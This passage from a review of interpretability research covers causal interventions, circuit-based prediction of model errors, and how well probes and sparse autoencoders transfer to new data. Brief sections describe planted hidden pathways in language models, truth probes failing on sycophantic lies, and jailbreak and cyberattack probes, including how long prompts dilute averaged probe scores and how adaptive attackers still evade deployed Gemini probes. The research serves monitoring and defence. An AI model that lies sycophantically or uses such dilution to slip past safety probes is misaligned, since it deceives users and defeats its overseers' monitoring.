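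*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. Patching the whole state gives the dormant part its normal value, so the patch can't activate the pathway this way. The gap between 46.7% for the direction and −8% for the whole state is therefore a warning sign. But the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% compared with 123.6%), so a gap alone doesn't prove that the mechanism is wrong.

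### Measuring distance from normal states

One precaution is to measure how unfamiliar the altered states are. Grant and colleagues did this for three methods of altering states in language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one set must move to match the other set. For all three methods, the altered states were further from natural states than natural states were from each other.

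Distance doesn't show whether the departure matters. In the three-unit network, patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), a state that no input produces. But the mismatch is in h₁, which has no effect on the output. Grant and colleagues call such departures harmless if the claim is only about what determines the output. The same departure could matter for a claim about the individual units.

They also give an example of a harmful departure. A small network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three ReLU units is positive. The third unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero for every natural input. One class-B input has the state (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units are zero, but the third is now 0.5, so the network chooses class A. This patch produces the expected result through a unit that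 natural class-A inputs never activate.

To reduce the distance, Grant and colleagues added a term to the DAS training loss that pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. In a language model, a small weight on this term reduced the distance without lowering accuracy. In a simpler network, training on a modified version of the term alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and helped the learned directions transfer to new classes. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

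Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested that risk by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which successful interventions depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the interventions that depended on a planted pathway, in every model. These interventions tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine change often has to be larger.

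Their own test instead limits each later neuron to the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. This worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, but it was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Projecting the activations onto nearby natural ones helped in some models but not all.

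DAS often found the planted pathways. When individual neurons left their normal ranges, at least 81% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on these pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty on unusual activity in later layers cut this share from nearly 100% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was less effective when the researchers prevented DAS from using the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its successes on the pronoun task still used the planted pathways.

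### What can an intervention still establish?

These problems seem less common in models without planted pathways. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. The main exception was a restricted form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement relied heavily on such neurons in some settings. But the same check detected at most 2.6% of planted cases in which only the combination of neurons was unusual, so the 0.8% figure doesn't rule out cases of that kind.

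A successful patch shows that changing a state in a particular way is enough to change the output, which may be all someone needs to control a model. To claim that the model normally uses the same mechanism, researchers need other evidence. Makelov and colleagues, for example, confirmed where GPT-2 stores the order of the names by finding a second direction in the residual stream. They found it from its effect on the name-mover heads' attention, without training it on the model's answers, and patching along it lowered the logit difference by 111.5%. Wu and colleagues also found the signal in the residual stream, where their patches changed 70% of answers, and hardly any of it in the MLP. The two groups therefore agree about where this information is, though they dispute what to call the effect in the MLP.

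Comparing an intervention's effects at different positions in the text can also help. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked that its interventions in Gemma 3 kept activations within their natural range of size and direction, though Liu and Chen's results suggest that this check alone is weak evidence. The interventions also disturbed activations about equally at several positions but had the expected effect at only one, which general disruption would not easily explain.

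The size of an ablation's effect is more informative if it is similar across several replacement values, though other components can still hide part of the effect by offsetting it.

Even a well-supported intervention may work differently in another context. In an extension of Grant and colleagues' small network, a context signal normally changes the answer to a third class only when it exceeds 1. The patch lowers that threshold to 0.75. The patched network therefore gives the expected answer when the signal is 0.5, but at 0.9 it gives the third class, which neither the patch nor the context signal would have produced alone.

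## Can knowledge of a mechanism predict behaviour on new inputs?

An intervention shows how a model responds when researchers change its internal state, but most people change only the prompt. They need to know what the unmodified model will do with untried prompts. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), detecting failures to generalise is still a significant challenge for interpretability. Several recent studies have made progress. Some predict only that an answer is likely to be wrong, which is enough to flag it for checking, while others predict which answer the model will give.

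### Deriving a wrong answer from a circuit

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, and circuits for simple tasks are about 16 times smaller than in ordinary (dense) models with a similar loss.

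One of these circuits decides how to close a list. A flat list needs "]" and a nested list needs "]]". Gao and colleagues are reasonably confident that the circuit works in three steps:

1. One channel of an attention head is active at every open bracket.
2. The head attends almost equally to all earlier positions, so it writes the average of this signal to the residual stream.
3. A head in a later layer raises the logit of "]]" if the average is above a threshold.

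If the signal is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, then

average = open brackets / tokens so far.

This is a flawed measure of nesting, because it also depends on the length of the text and on brackets outside the list. The table shows the consequences with invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15:

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
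| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment with an open bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | ]] | ] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ] | ]] |

Gao and colleagues derived both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then produced them in the model. When they put unmatched open brackets in a code comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with "]]". When they made a nested list very long, the complete model wrote "]", and this error closely followed the fall in the averaged signal. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability, so the weakness is not peculiar to sparse models. (A shared mistake doesn't prove that the dense models have the same circuit.)

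High accuracy on ordinary lists would not have revealed these failures. By comparison, researchers found the failures of the later-years circuit in GPT-2 small by trying prompts. The bracket circuit also shows which wrong answer to expect, although with only two possible answers, this follows from predicting an error. To predict how long a list must be before the model fails, researchers need to measure the signal and the threshold as well as know the three steps.

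Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a comparable weakness in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model tracks the number of characters in the current line to decide where to break lines in fixed-width text. They found character sequences, which they call "visual illusions", that disrupt this count. According to Li and colleagues, the researchers proposed this specific failure after inspecting attention patterns.

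### Predicting which rule a model will follow

Li and colleagues used only the models' attention on familiar strings to predict whether each of the 270 parentheses models would follow the nesting rule or the counting rule. The two rules give opposite labels to the new strings, so predicting a model's rule also predicts its answers.

They repeated the test on 79 transformers that write out a sentence instead of choosing between two labels. These models turn English statements into questions, so "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could do this by moving the first auxiliary verb or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause, and the two rules gave the same result on all the training sentences. The rules give different results on "My unicorn that can wait does move the dogs", where the first would move "can" and the second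 would move "does". Models with an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences were much more likely to move the right word on new ones.

Ablations give mixed evidence about whether these heads carry out the rule. Li and colleagues forced every head in the parentheses models to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Some heads had attended to the places where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones, and models with these heads became worse at rejecting badly nested strings. Other heads, called sign-matching heads, attend to those places only if the string also ends with too many closing parentheses. Models whose heads behaved this way on the new strings became better at rejecting those strings after the ablation. Sign-matching attention therefore indicates that a model follows the nesting rule, even though it interferes with the rule. In the question models,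 ablating the heads' attention barely changed behaviour on new sentences.

The prediction about the whole model was also more reliable than a description of the individual heads would have been, because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to consistently attending to the violations on new ones. The ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and this effect was only weakly correlated (0.24) with its effect on new strings, so a component that looks unimportant on familiar inputs can matter a great deal on others.

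This approach depends on having many similar models to compare and on knowing which rules they might have learned.

### Checking whether a known mechanism has worked

For a large language model, researchers rarely have hundreds of retrained copies. They can instead find a mechanism on familiar prompts and check whether it still works on a new one. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, did this for five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each task has an intermediate quantity that earlier work had identified:

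| Task | Intermediate quantity | How the new prompts differ |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Which name repeats | Chinese names; a question about a story |
| Judging whether a price is within a range | Whether it passes each limit | Another currency symbol; typos |
| Naming a city's country | The country | Another language; different examples |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | The position of the answer | Options called "Alfa" and "Bravo"; a misleading extra option |
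| Pretending not to know the Harry Potter books | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; a reworded request |

Huang and colleagues call the new prompts out-of-distribution relative to the prompts they used to locate the mechanism. They don't claim that such text was rare in Llama's training data. They looked for changes that preserved the task but lowered the model's accuracy. The drop ranged from one percentage point for the longer Harry Potter passages to 27 points for the IOI story.

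Their main method is counterfactual simulation. Suppose a new IOI prompt has Li Bai and Du Fu working at a school, and Du Fu decides to give someone a book. The second of the two names is the one that repeats, so the right answer is "Li Bai". The method has five steps:

1. Use DAS on correctly answered prompts to find the part of the residual stream that stores which name repeats.
2. Run the model on the new prompt and copy that part of its activations.
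3. Insert the copy while the model processes a familiar prompt that it normally answers correctly, such as one about John and Mary in which John gives something away.
4. Check whether the answer changes as the algorithm implies. If the copied signal means "the second name repeats", the model should now answer "John" instead of "Mary".
5. Repeat this with other familiar prompts. The score is the share of them that give the implied answer.

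A high score means that the signal is clear enough to work in other contexts, so the model has probably computed it properly. (A variant of the method uses the probabilities of the first few tokens instead of the share of answers.)

The basic method takes the implied answer from the model's own response to the new prompt, so it needs no answer key. For IOI, Huang and colleagues say the position can come from either the prompt or the response. Working out which name repeats in the prompt reveals the right answer, so that option would not help on a task where nobody knows the answer.

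The second method, value probing, takes less work, and its classifier needs no examples of wrong answers. The researchers train a linear classifier on the same part of the residual stream to recognise the quantity's value, such as "first name" or "second name". On a new prompt, the score is the probability of the classifier's most likely value. A score of 0.98 suggests that the model's state clearly represents one value, while 0.51 suggests that it lies between two.

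### How well does the check work?

Huang and colleagues measured success with the AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The measure doesn't depend on a cut-off, so a high AUC-ROC doesn't establish which score is low enough to reject an answer.

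The comparison included two established methods. Confidence scores average the log-probabilities of the tokens the model writes. Correctness probes are classifiers trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations, for example those at the last token of the prompt.

On familiar prompts, knowing the mechanism brought no consistent advantage. Counterfactual simulation reached 0.999 on IOI, compared with 0.935 for the best confidence score, but on prices it reached only 0.907, compared with 0.955 for a probe at the last token.

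On the new prompts, counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The table gives one setting for each task. Its confidence column shows the best of four versions, which slightly favours the confidence method.

| New prompts | Confidence | Probe at last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
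| IOI with Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Cities, with examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Prices in another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| MMLU with a misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

The advantage is large where researchers understand the mechanism well, as in IOI, and small on the last two tasks. The Harry Potter result varied by about 0.056 between runs, which is more than its lead over the best confidence score. On MMLU, questions about law and algebra share little except the multiple-choice format, so the known mechanism covers only the last part of the computation. Value probing is less dependable and did worse than the best confidence score on three of these five sets.

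The advantage also depends on how much the new prompts reduce accuracy. When the examples in the city task came from Vietnam, Llama's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and the best confidence score did about as well as counterfactual simulation (0.933 and 0.932). When they came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and the best confidence score dropped to 0.739 while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

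Successfully patching a quantity isn't enough to predict whether a model will answer new inputs correctly. Some representations in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not its final answer is right.

None of these scores indicates which wrong answer the model will give. Counterfactual simulation usually needs the model's answer to produce a score, so it is more a way to check answers than to forecast them.

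### Arithmetic in words

Models can use the same arithmetic neurons for different formats, as Llama-3 8B does, but changing the format of a sum can also stop a model from using a mechanism it has. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the use of a circuit found on problems written in digits predicts success on the same problems written in words.

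Thirteen models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights were tested on 2,000 additions and subtractions, such as 44 + 22. The median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, but only 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

To find the circuit, they paired each problem with a version that had the opposite signs, such as 44 − 22. They measured how strongly the model preferred its own answer to the original problem over its answer to the reversed one, and scaled this preference to be 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the reversed prompt. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron at the last position of the prompt contributed to the preference. Using the model's own answers matters for the Italian problems, for example, because a search based on the right answers would look for the source of answers the model rarely gives.

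The 1% of neurons with the highest average scores on digits form the numeric circuit. De Varda and colleagues used it to define two measures:

overlap = IoU of the top 1% of neurons for words and the top 1% for digits,

loading = sum of the numeric circuit's attribution scores on one problem.

Overlap describes how a model handles a whole format, while loading describes a single problem. Two random selections of 1% would have an overlap of about 0.005, so even the lowest average in the table is well above chance. The last two columns give correlations, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

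| Format | Average overlap | Overlap and accuracy, across models | Loading and correctness, across problems (median model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 0.145 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Spanish words | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Italian words | 0.069 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

Models perform better on formats with more overlap. The correlation across models was statistically significant for English and Spanish but not for Italian (p = 0.10), and 13 models are too few to measure any of these correlations precisely. The correlation across problems was significant in 12 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian.

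To check these estimates, de Varda and colleagues also patched the numeric circuit directly. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, patching had a larger effect on problems the model answered correctly. This difference was much weaker when they patched random neurons.

### Why is failure easier to predict than success?

The models almost always failed on problems that barely engaged the numeric circuit. They were more accurate on problems that engaged it more strongly, but it was also harder to predict whether a given answer would be right.

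De Varda and colleagues have no theory that explains their results, but the asymmetry is what one would expect if the circuit is necessary and not sufficient. In that case,

chance of a right answer = chance that the circuit works × chance that everything else works if it does.

If the circuit doesn't work, the chance of a right answer is zero, however well the other parts work. If the circuit is certain to work and everything else works 60% of the time, the chance of a right answer is 60%. The rest of the time, the model might, for example, misread a number word or write the result incorrectly.

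The models rarely succeed, which may also explain part of the asymmetry. Their median accuracy in Italian is 6.8%, so always predicting failure would be right about 93% of the time for the median model. Failure could be harder to predict in a task with backup components, such as IOI, where the model could still answer correctly when a name-mover is inactive.

De Varda and colleagues compared loading with simpler predictors in Llama-3.1 8B. The strongest of these was answer entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens just before it answers. In English, loading explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness and entropy explained 11.9%. Entropy explained much more than loading in Spanish (20.4% compared with 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% compared with 6.0%).

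These results give less support for predicting behaviour from mechanisms than those of Huang and colleagues, because a measure that requires no knowledge of the circuit did at least as well as loading in every format. Loading still matched or beat two probes trained on 2,000 labelled numeric problems, and it remained a significant predictor when the analysis included all the other measures. It may therefore be most useful in combination with entropy.

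### Circuit stability

A model might also use different circuits for parts of a task that ought to need the same method. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes using this as a warning of poor generalisation. Instead of deciding which edges are in a circuit, Sun gives every edge a number:

importance = average change in performance when the edge is ablated.

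Sun then divides the task into subtasks and checks whether the edges rank in the same order on each. He measures this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical, even if the edges' scores differ. A model's circuit stability is the average correlation between randomly chosen pairs of subtasks. If the task can be divided in several ways, the stability is the lowest of their averages.

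In Gemma-2 2B, Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. The subtasks formed about five clusters when the minimum correlation for a match was 0.6. Problems with a longer first number were in a different cluster from problems with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect a sum. This suggests that the model treats the two orders differently. Its accuracy also differed between them, in some cases by more than 20%.

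A model's circuit should sometimes change when its input does. Sun gave another model, phi-1.5, logical expressions with and without parentheses. When the only operator was "not", adding parentheses didn't change the right answer, but the model used different circuits and its accuracy fell by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", adding parentheses again changed the circuits, but accuracy held steady. Sun considers this second change appropriate because parentheses can alter the meaning of such expressions. The stability scores alone can't distinguish these cases, so the method depends on knowing when the circuit should change.

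Sun also found that asking two larger models to reason step by step made their circuits more stable and their answers more accurate on questions about sports. This doesn't show that stability caused the gain in accuracy. The study's evidence that stability and accuracy are related is stronger than its evidence that stability can predict accuracy on an untested subtask.

### What a prediction requires

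The studies differ in how much they need to know about the new input:

| Study | What the prediction uses | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | The circuit and the new text | Which wrong answer the model gives |
| Li and colleagues | Attention on familiar inputs | Which rule the model follows, and so its answers |
| Huang and colleagues | Activations on the new prompt, and usually the answer | Whether the answer is right |
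| de Varda and colleagues | Activations and answers on the new problem and its reversed version | Whether the answer is right |
| Sun | Edge importance on examples of each subtask | Where accuracy is likely to change |

Only the first two kinds of prediction can be made before the model processes the new input, and both come from the smallest models in the table.

Most of these methods start from a task that the model already does well. De Varda and colleagues tested this requirement in Llama-3.1 8B by building one version of the numeric circuit from 1,600 problems that the model solved correctly and another from 400 that it got wrong. Loading on the first version correlated with correctness at 0.30 to 0.38 in the three languages. Loading on the second correlated at −0.05 to 0.11, although the smaller number of problems may have contributed to the difference. When the researchers selected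 problems so that accuracy was 80% in every format, a circuit from any format, not only digits, predicted correctness in all the others. For a task that a model has never done well, these methods would have no reliable circuit to start from.

Most of the methods also need a mechanism that someone has already identified. Huang and colleagues relied on algorithms that other researchers had proposed and tested, though their MMLU results show that a partial account of the mechanism can help a little. De Varda and colleagues needed only a list of neurons, but such a list isn't enough to work out what the model will answer.

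The bracket predictions required the most detailed knowledge. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. They hope to study larger models by linking them to sparse ones, but they acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

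## Do probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors work on new data?

Huang and colleagues' correctness probe at the last token did only slightly better than guessing on IOI prompts with Chinese names. Researchers fit such a probe to a few hundred or a few thousand examples, so it has its own training distribution, usually far narrower than the model's. The same problem affects sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, which researchers also train on a model's activations.

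### How the three tools work

A linear probe is a classifier that reads a concept, such as whether a statement is true, from an activation vector x. It computes

probability = σ(w·x + b),

where w is a vector of trained weights, b is a trained constant and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. For example, σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(2) is about 0.88. Training requires activations with labels, such as "true" and "false".

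A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites an activation vector h as a combination of a few features from a very long list. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives the general form. With ReLU as the nonlinear function, an encoder calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder rebuilds the vector:

z = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc),

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec.

Each number in z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. A common training loss is

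loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in z).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the activations to zero. Ideally, the second term would count the active features, but gradient descent can't minimise a count, so the term sums their activations instead. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) notes that minimising the sum may not give the sparsest result. Some newer SAEs keep only the largest activations and set the rest to zero.

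A steering vector changes what a model does. In the usual method, researchers take questions with two possible answers, one of which shows a behaviour such as agreeing with the user. They record the residual stream at the answer for both options and average the differences:

v = average of [a(answer with the behaviour) − a(answer without it)].

They then add λ·v to the residual stream while the model processes a new prompt. A positive λ should strengthen the behaviour, and a negative one should weaken it.

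### Two reasons for the same failure

Suppose a truth probe works on its training data and fails on new data. It may have learned a feature that happened to accompany truth in the training data, or the model may represent truth differently in the new data. The table gives an invented example of each, with activations of two numbers, h₁ and h₂:

| | Original data (true; false) | New data (true; false) | Original probe's score |
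|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated feature | (1, 1); (−1, −1) | (1, −1); (−1, 1) | h₁ + h₂ |
| Different representation | (1, 0); (−1, 0) | (0, 1); (0, −1) | h₁ |

In the first row, h₁ represents truth and h₂ represents something irrelevant, such as sentence length. In the second row, the model represents truth with h₁ in the original data and with h₂ in the new data. In both cases, the original probe gives every new statement a score of 0.

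Retraining the probe on the new data doesn't show which explanation is right, because the retrained probe works in both cases (h₁ − h₂ in the first row, h₂ in the second). So does a probe trained on both datasets together (h₁ in the first row, h₁ + h₂ in the second). A better test is to train the probe on more data of the original kind in which truth and sentence length vary independently. This would fix the probe in the first row, because only h₁ would then predict truth, but not in the second, because h₂ never varies in data of the original kind. However, researchers have to guess which irrelevant feature to vary.

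### How far do truth probes transfer?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained truth probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts from fiction and ethical claims. In Llama-3.3-70B, every probe had an AUC-ROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on, and most worked well on the other kinds. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that probes transferred well between statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions.

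The probes failed on two kinds of lying, scoring about 0.55 on the datasets that tested them. In sycophantic lying, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other kind, the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement counted as a lie because the user expected a false one.

A probe that detected only literal truth would rank the statements in the second result backwards and score close to 0, while one that detected whether the model was doing what the user expected would score close to 1. The truth probes' scores were not close to either value.

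*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated versions. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on the original statements but had an AUC-ROC of about 0 on the negated ones. They had apparently learned a feature that correlates with truth, which is whether the statement would be true without the "not". The two are the same until a negation appears. Probes in the middle layers handled both kinds of statement, so choosing a later layer avoided the error.

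Probes seem to fail on sycophantic lies partly because of how the model represents them. In the 70-billion-weight Llama model, probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement had an AUC-ROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before the model was post-trained as an assistant, already too low for reliable detection, and 0.62 afterwards. The probes were trained on the same kinds of statement both times, so the drop suggests that post-training moved the model's representation of these lies away from those of the other kinds of statement.

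Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the datasets together, and it did about as well on each dataset as the best specialised probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists. But a joint probe can also succeed by adding together separate directions, as the second row of the table shows, so they ran two further tests.

First, they removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on one dataset at a time. These probes worked on their own dataset but did little better than chance on the others, so the model also has truth directions that are specific to one kind of statement. Second, they steered Llama-3.1-8B along each direction and measured the difference in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which makes the right answer only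 about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's answers. But they point out that the test put the general direction at a disadvantage, because that direction includes sycophancy and the questions were purely factual.

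Comparing the probes' weights is another way to look for a shared representation. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most pairs of truth probes from different tasks point in nearly perpendicular directions, with successful transfer only between better-aligned pairs. Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary angle is misleading because it counts thousands of dimensions in which activations barely vary. They weight each dimension by its variation in the new data:

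similarity = w_A·Σ·w_B / √[(w_A·Σ·w_A)(w_B·Σ·w_B)],

where w_A and w_B are the probes from the original and new data, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the new data. This measure accounts for 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the formula is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. If the new data's own probe is nearly perfect, a probe that agrees with it must also do well. The formula also requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the new data, so it explains transfer after the fact and can't forecast it for data without labels.

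### Changes of topic, format and length

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that the truth direction for medical questions stayed mostly intact when the register changed, such as from formal to informal language. Moving to another collection of questions did more damage than a change of register or medical specialty, even when both collections came from exams.

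Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, measured this decline in stages for probes that predict whether a model's answer is right. Their score, the prediction-rejection ratio, is based on discarding the least certain answers first and measuring the quality of the rest:

score = (probe − random order) / (perfect order − random order).

A perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, using a small neural network as the probe and averaging over three test datasets in each column:

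| What the probe trained on | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training examples | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, for the same task and another | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Training on several datasets for a different task worked better than training on one dataset for the same task, so the variety of the training data may matter as much as its similarity to the test task. But the researchers warn that their categories combine several changes, such as task, topic and answer length.

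For short answers, it would have been safer to use the probability the model assigns to its own answer, a much simpler method that needs no training. It scored 0.57, higher than this probe in every row but the first. Stacey and colleagues combined the two methods, giving the probability more weight the further an input's activations were from the probe's training data. The combination scored between 0.57 and 0.66 in all five settings. It did not help with long answers, where the model's probability was useless (−0.01).

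A poorly chosen probe can still score well on familiar data. On a smaller set of tests, averaged over Llama and Gemma, a probe on the middle layer scored 0.58 on familiar data and a probe on the last layer scored 0.52. When the training data came from a different task, the middle-layer probe scored 0.25 and the last-layer probe scored −0.05.

Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes still worked when trained separately on each dataset, so the information was still present. They think its relationship to correctness changes between datasets. This is plausible, but retraining would also work if the original probe had relied on a correlated feature.

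A different comparison supports the second explanation for long answers. The usual labels came from AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency. When the researchers trained the probe on another language model's judgements but still tested it against AlignScore, its score on long answers in familiar data fell from 0.39 to −0.08. The model and the answers were the same, so the fall can't be due to a change in representation. The probe had learned something specific to how its labels were made.

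Input length can cause a third kind of failure, in which the probe's weights still work but its method of combining scores doesn't. A common probe averages w·x over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose a dangerous request has 50 tokens that each score 2, and every other token is harmless and scores −1. With a threshold of 0, the probe catches the request in a 100-token prompt, where the average is (50 × 2 − 50) / 100 = 0.5, but misses it in a 10,000-token prompt, where the average is (100 − 9,950) / 10,000 = −0.985.

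Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained to detect requests for cyberattacks in short prompts generalised poorly to long ones. Averaging over a long prompt can dilute a short dangerous passage, while probes that weight tokens by attention raised too many false alarms. Their replacement, which scores every token in several ways and adds up the highest score of each kind, did better on long prompts without being trained on any. Since the training data hadn't changed, this suggests that much of the problem came from how the earlier probes combined scores across tokens. Google used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini, though the new designs did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probes.

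### Do sparse autoencoders transfer better?

An SAE might help a probe avoid relying on correlated features. Researchers can give the probe only the few SAE features that differ most between the two classes, instead of thousands of uninterpreted numbers. If those features correspond to real concepts, the probe should be less likely to use irrelevant ones.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with ordinary logistic regression probes trained directly on the model's activations. The tests used 113 classification datasets and were run mainly on Gemma-2-9B. Eight of the datasets also had test data with changes such as another language or altered names. On the changed data, the logistic regression probes did better on average than the SAE probes.

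The researchers then tested whether irrelevant SAE features caused the loss in performance. For a task that asks whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", they had another language model rank the features by relevance and removed the least relevant ones. This should have restored most of the lost performance if those features were the cause, but it raised the AUC-ROC by only 0.024, and by 0.052 on a second task.

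The problem was the relevant feature itself, which scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French and didn't respond at all to the French translation of "living room". Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad, much as descriptions of BERT neurons from a single dataset could be. This doesn't prove that Gemma represents the idea separately in each language, because the SAE may have failed to isolate a shared direction, or another feature may respond to the French phrase. Testing an English-trained linear probe and the remaining SAE features on the French sentences could distinguish these possibilities.

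Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on new datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new data. A probe using a single sparse autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features could fit it and worked on new examples of the familiar kinds, but they did distinctly worse on the new datasets and jailbreaks.

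The linear probes' success shows that the model's activations contain a direction that works for both familiar and new jailbreaks, so a change in how the model represents harmful intent can't be the main cause. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ instead of the original activation h. This probe did significantly worse on the new data, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information the probe needed. The team gave research on improving SAEs a lower priority but still found SAEs useful for spotting irrelevant differences in their datasets, such as prompts that ended in brackets.

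Linear probes are not always more reliable than SAE features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked inside Gemma 2 for signals of whether a question is answerable. On questions about short passages, linear probes were about 0.9 accurate and the best SAE features about 0.8. Both transferred unevenly to new data. Some SAE features matched the linear probe on similar questions from another dataset, but the linear probe did badly on questions about celebrities, and the SAE features did badly on yes/no questions.

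The SAE did contain good features for the yes/no questions, equations with missing values and celebrities, but the search on passages had not selected them. This fits the idea that the model represents several kinds of answerability separately, but it isn't conclusive, because a search through the SAE's about 131,000 features can find one that fits a quirk of the new dataset. Testing the newly found features on another dataset of the same type would help rule that out. Adding more features to the original probe improved its accuracy on passages but didn't raise its performance elsewhere above that of the best single feature.

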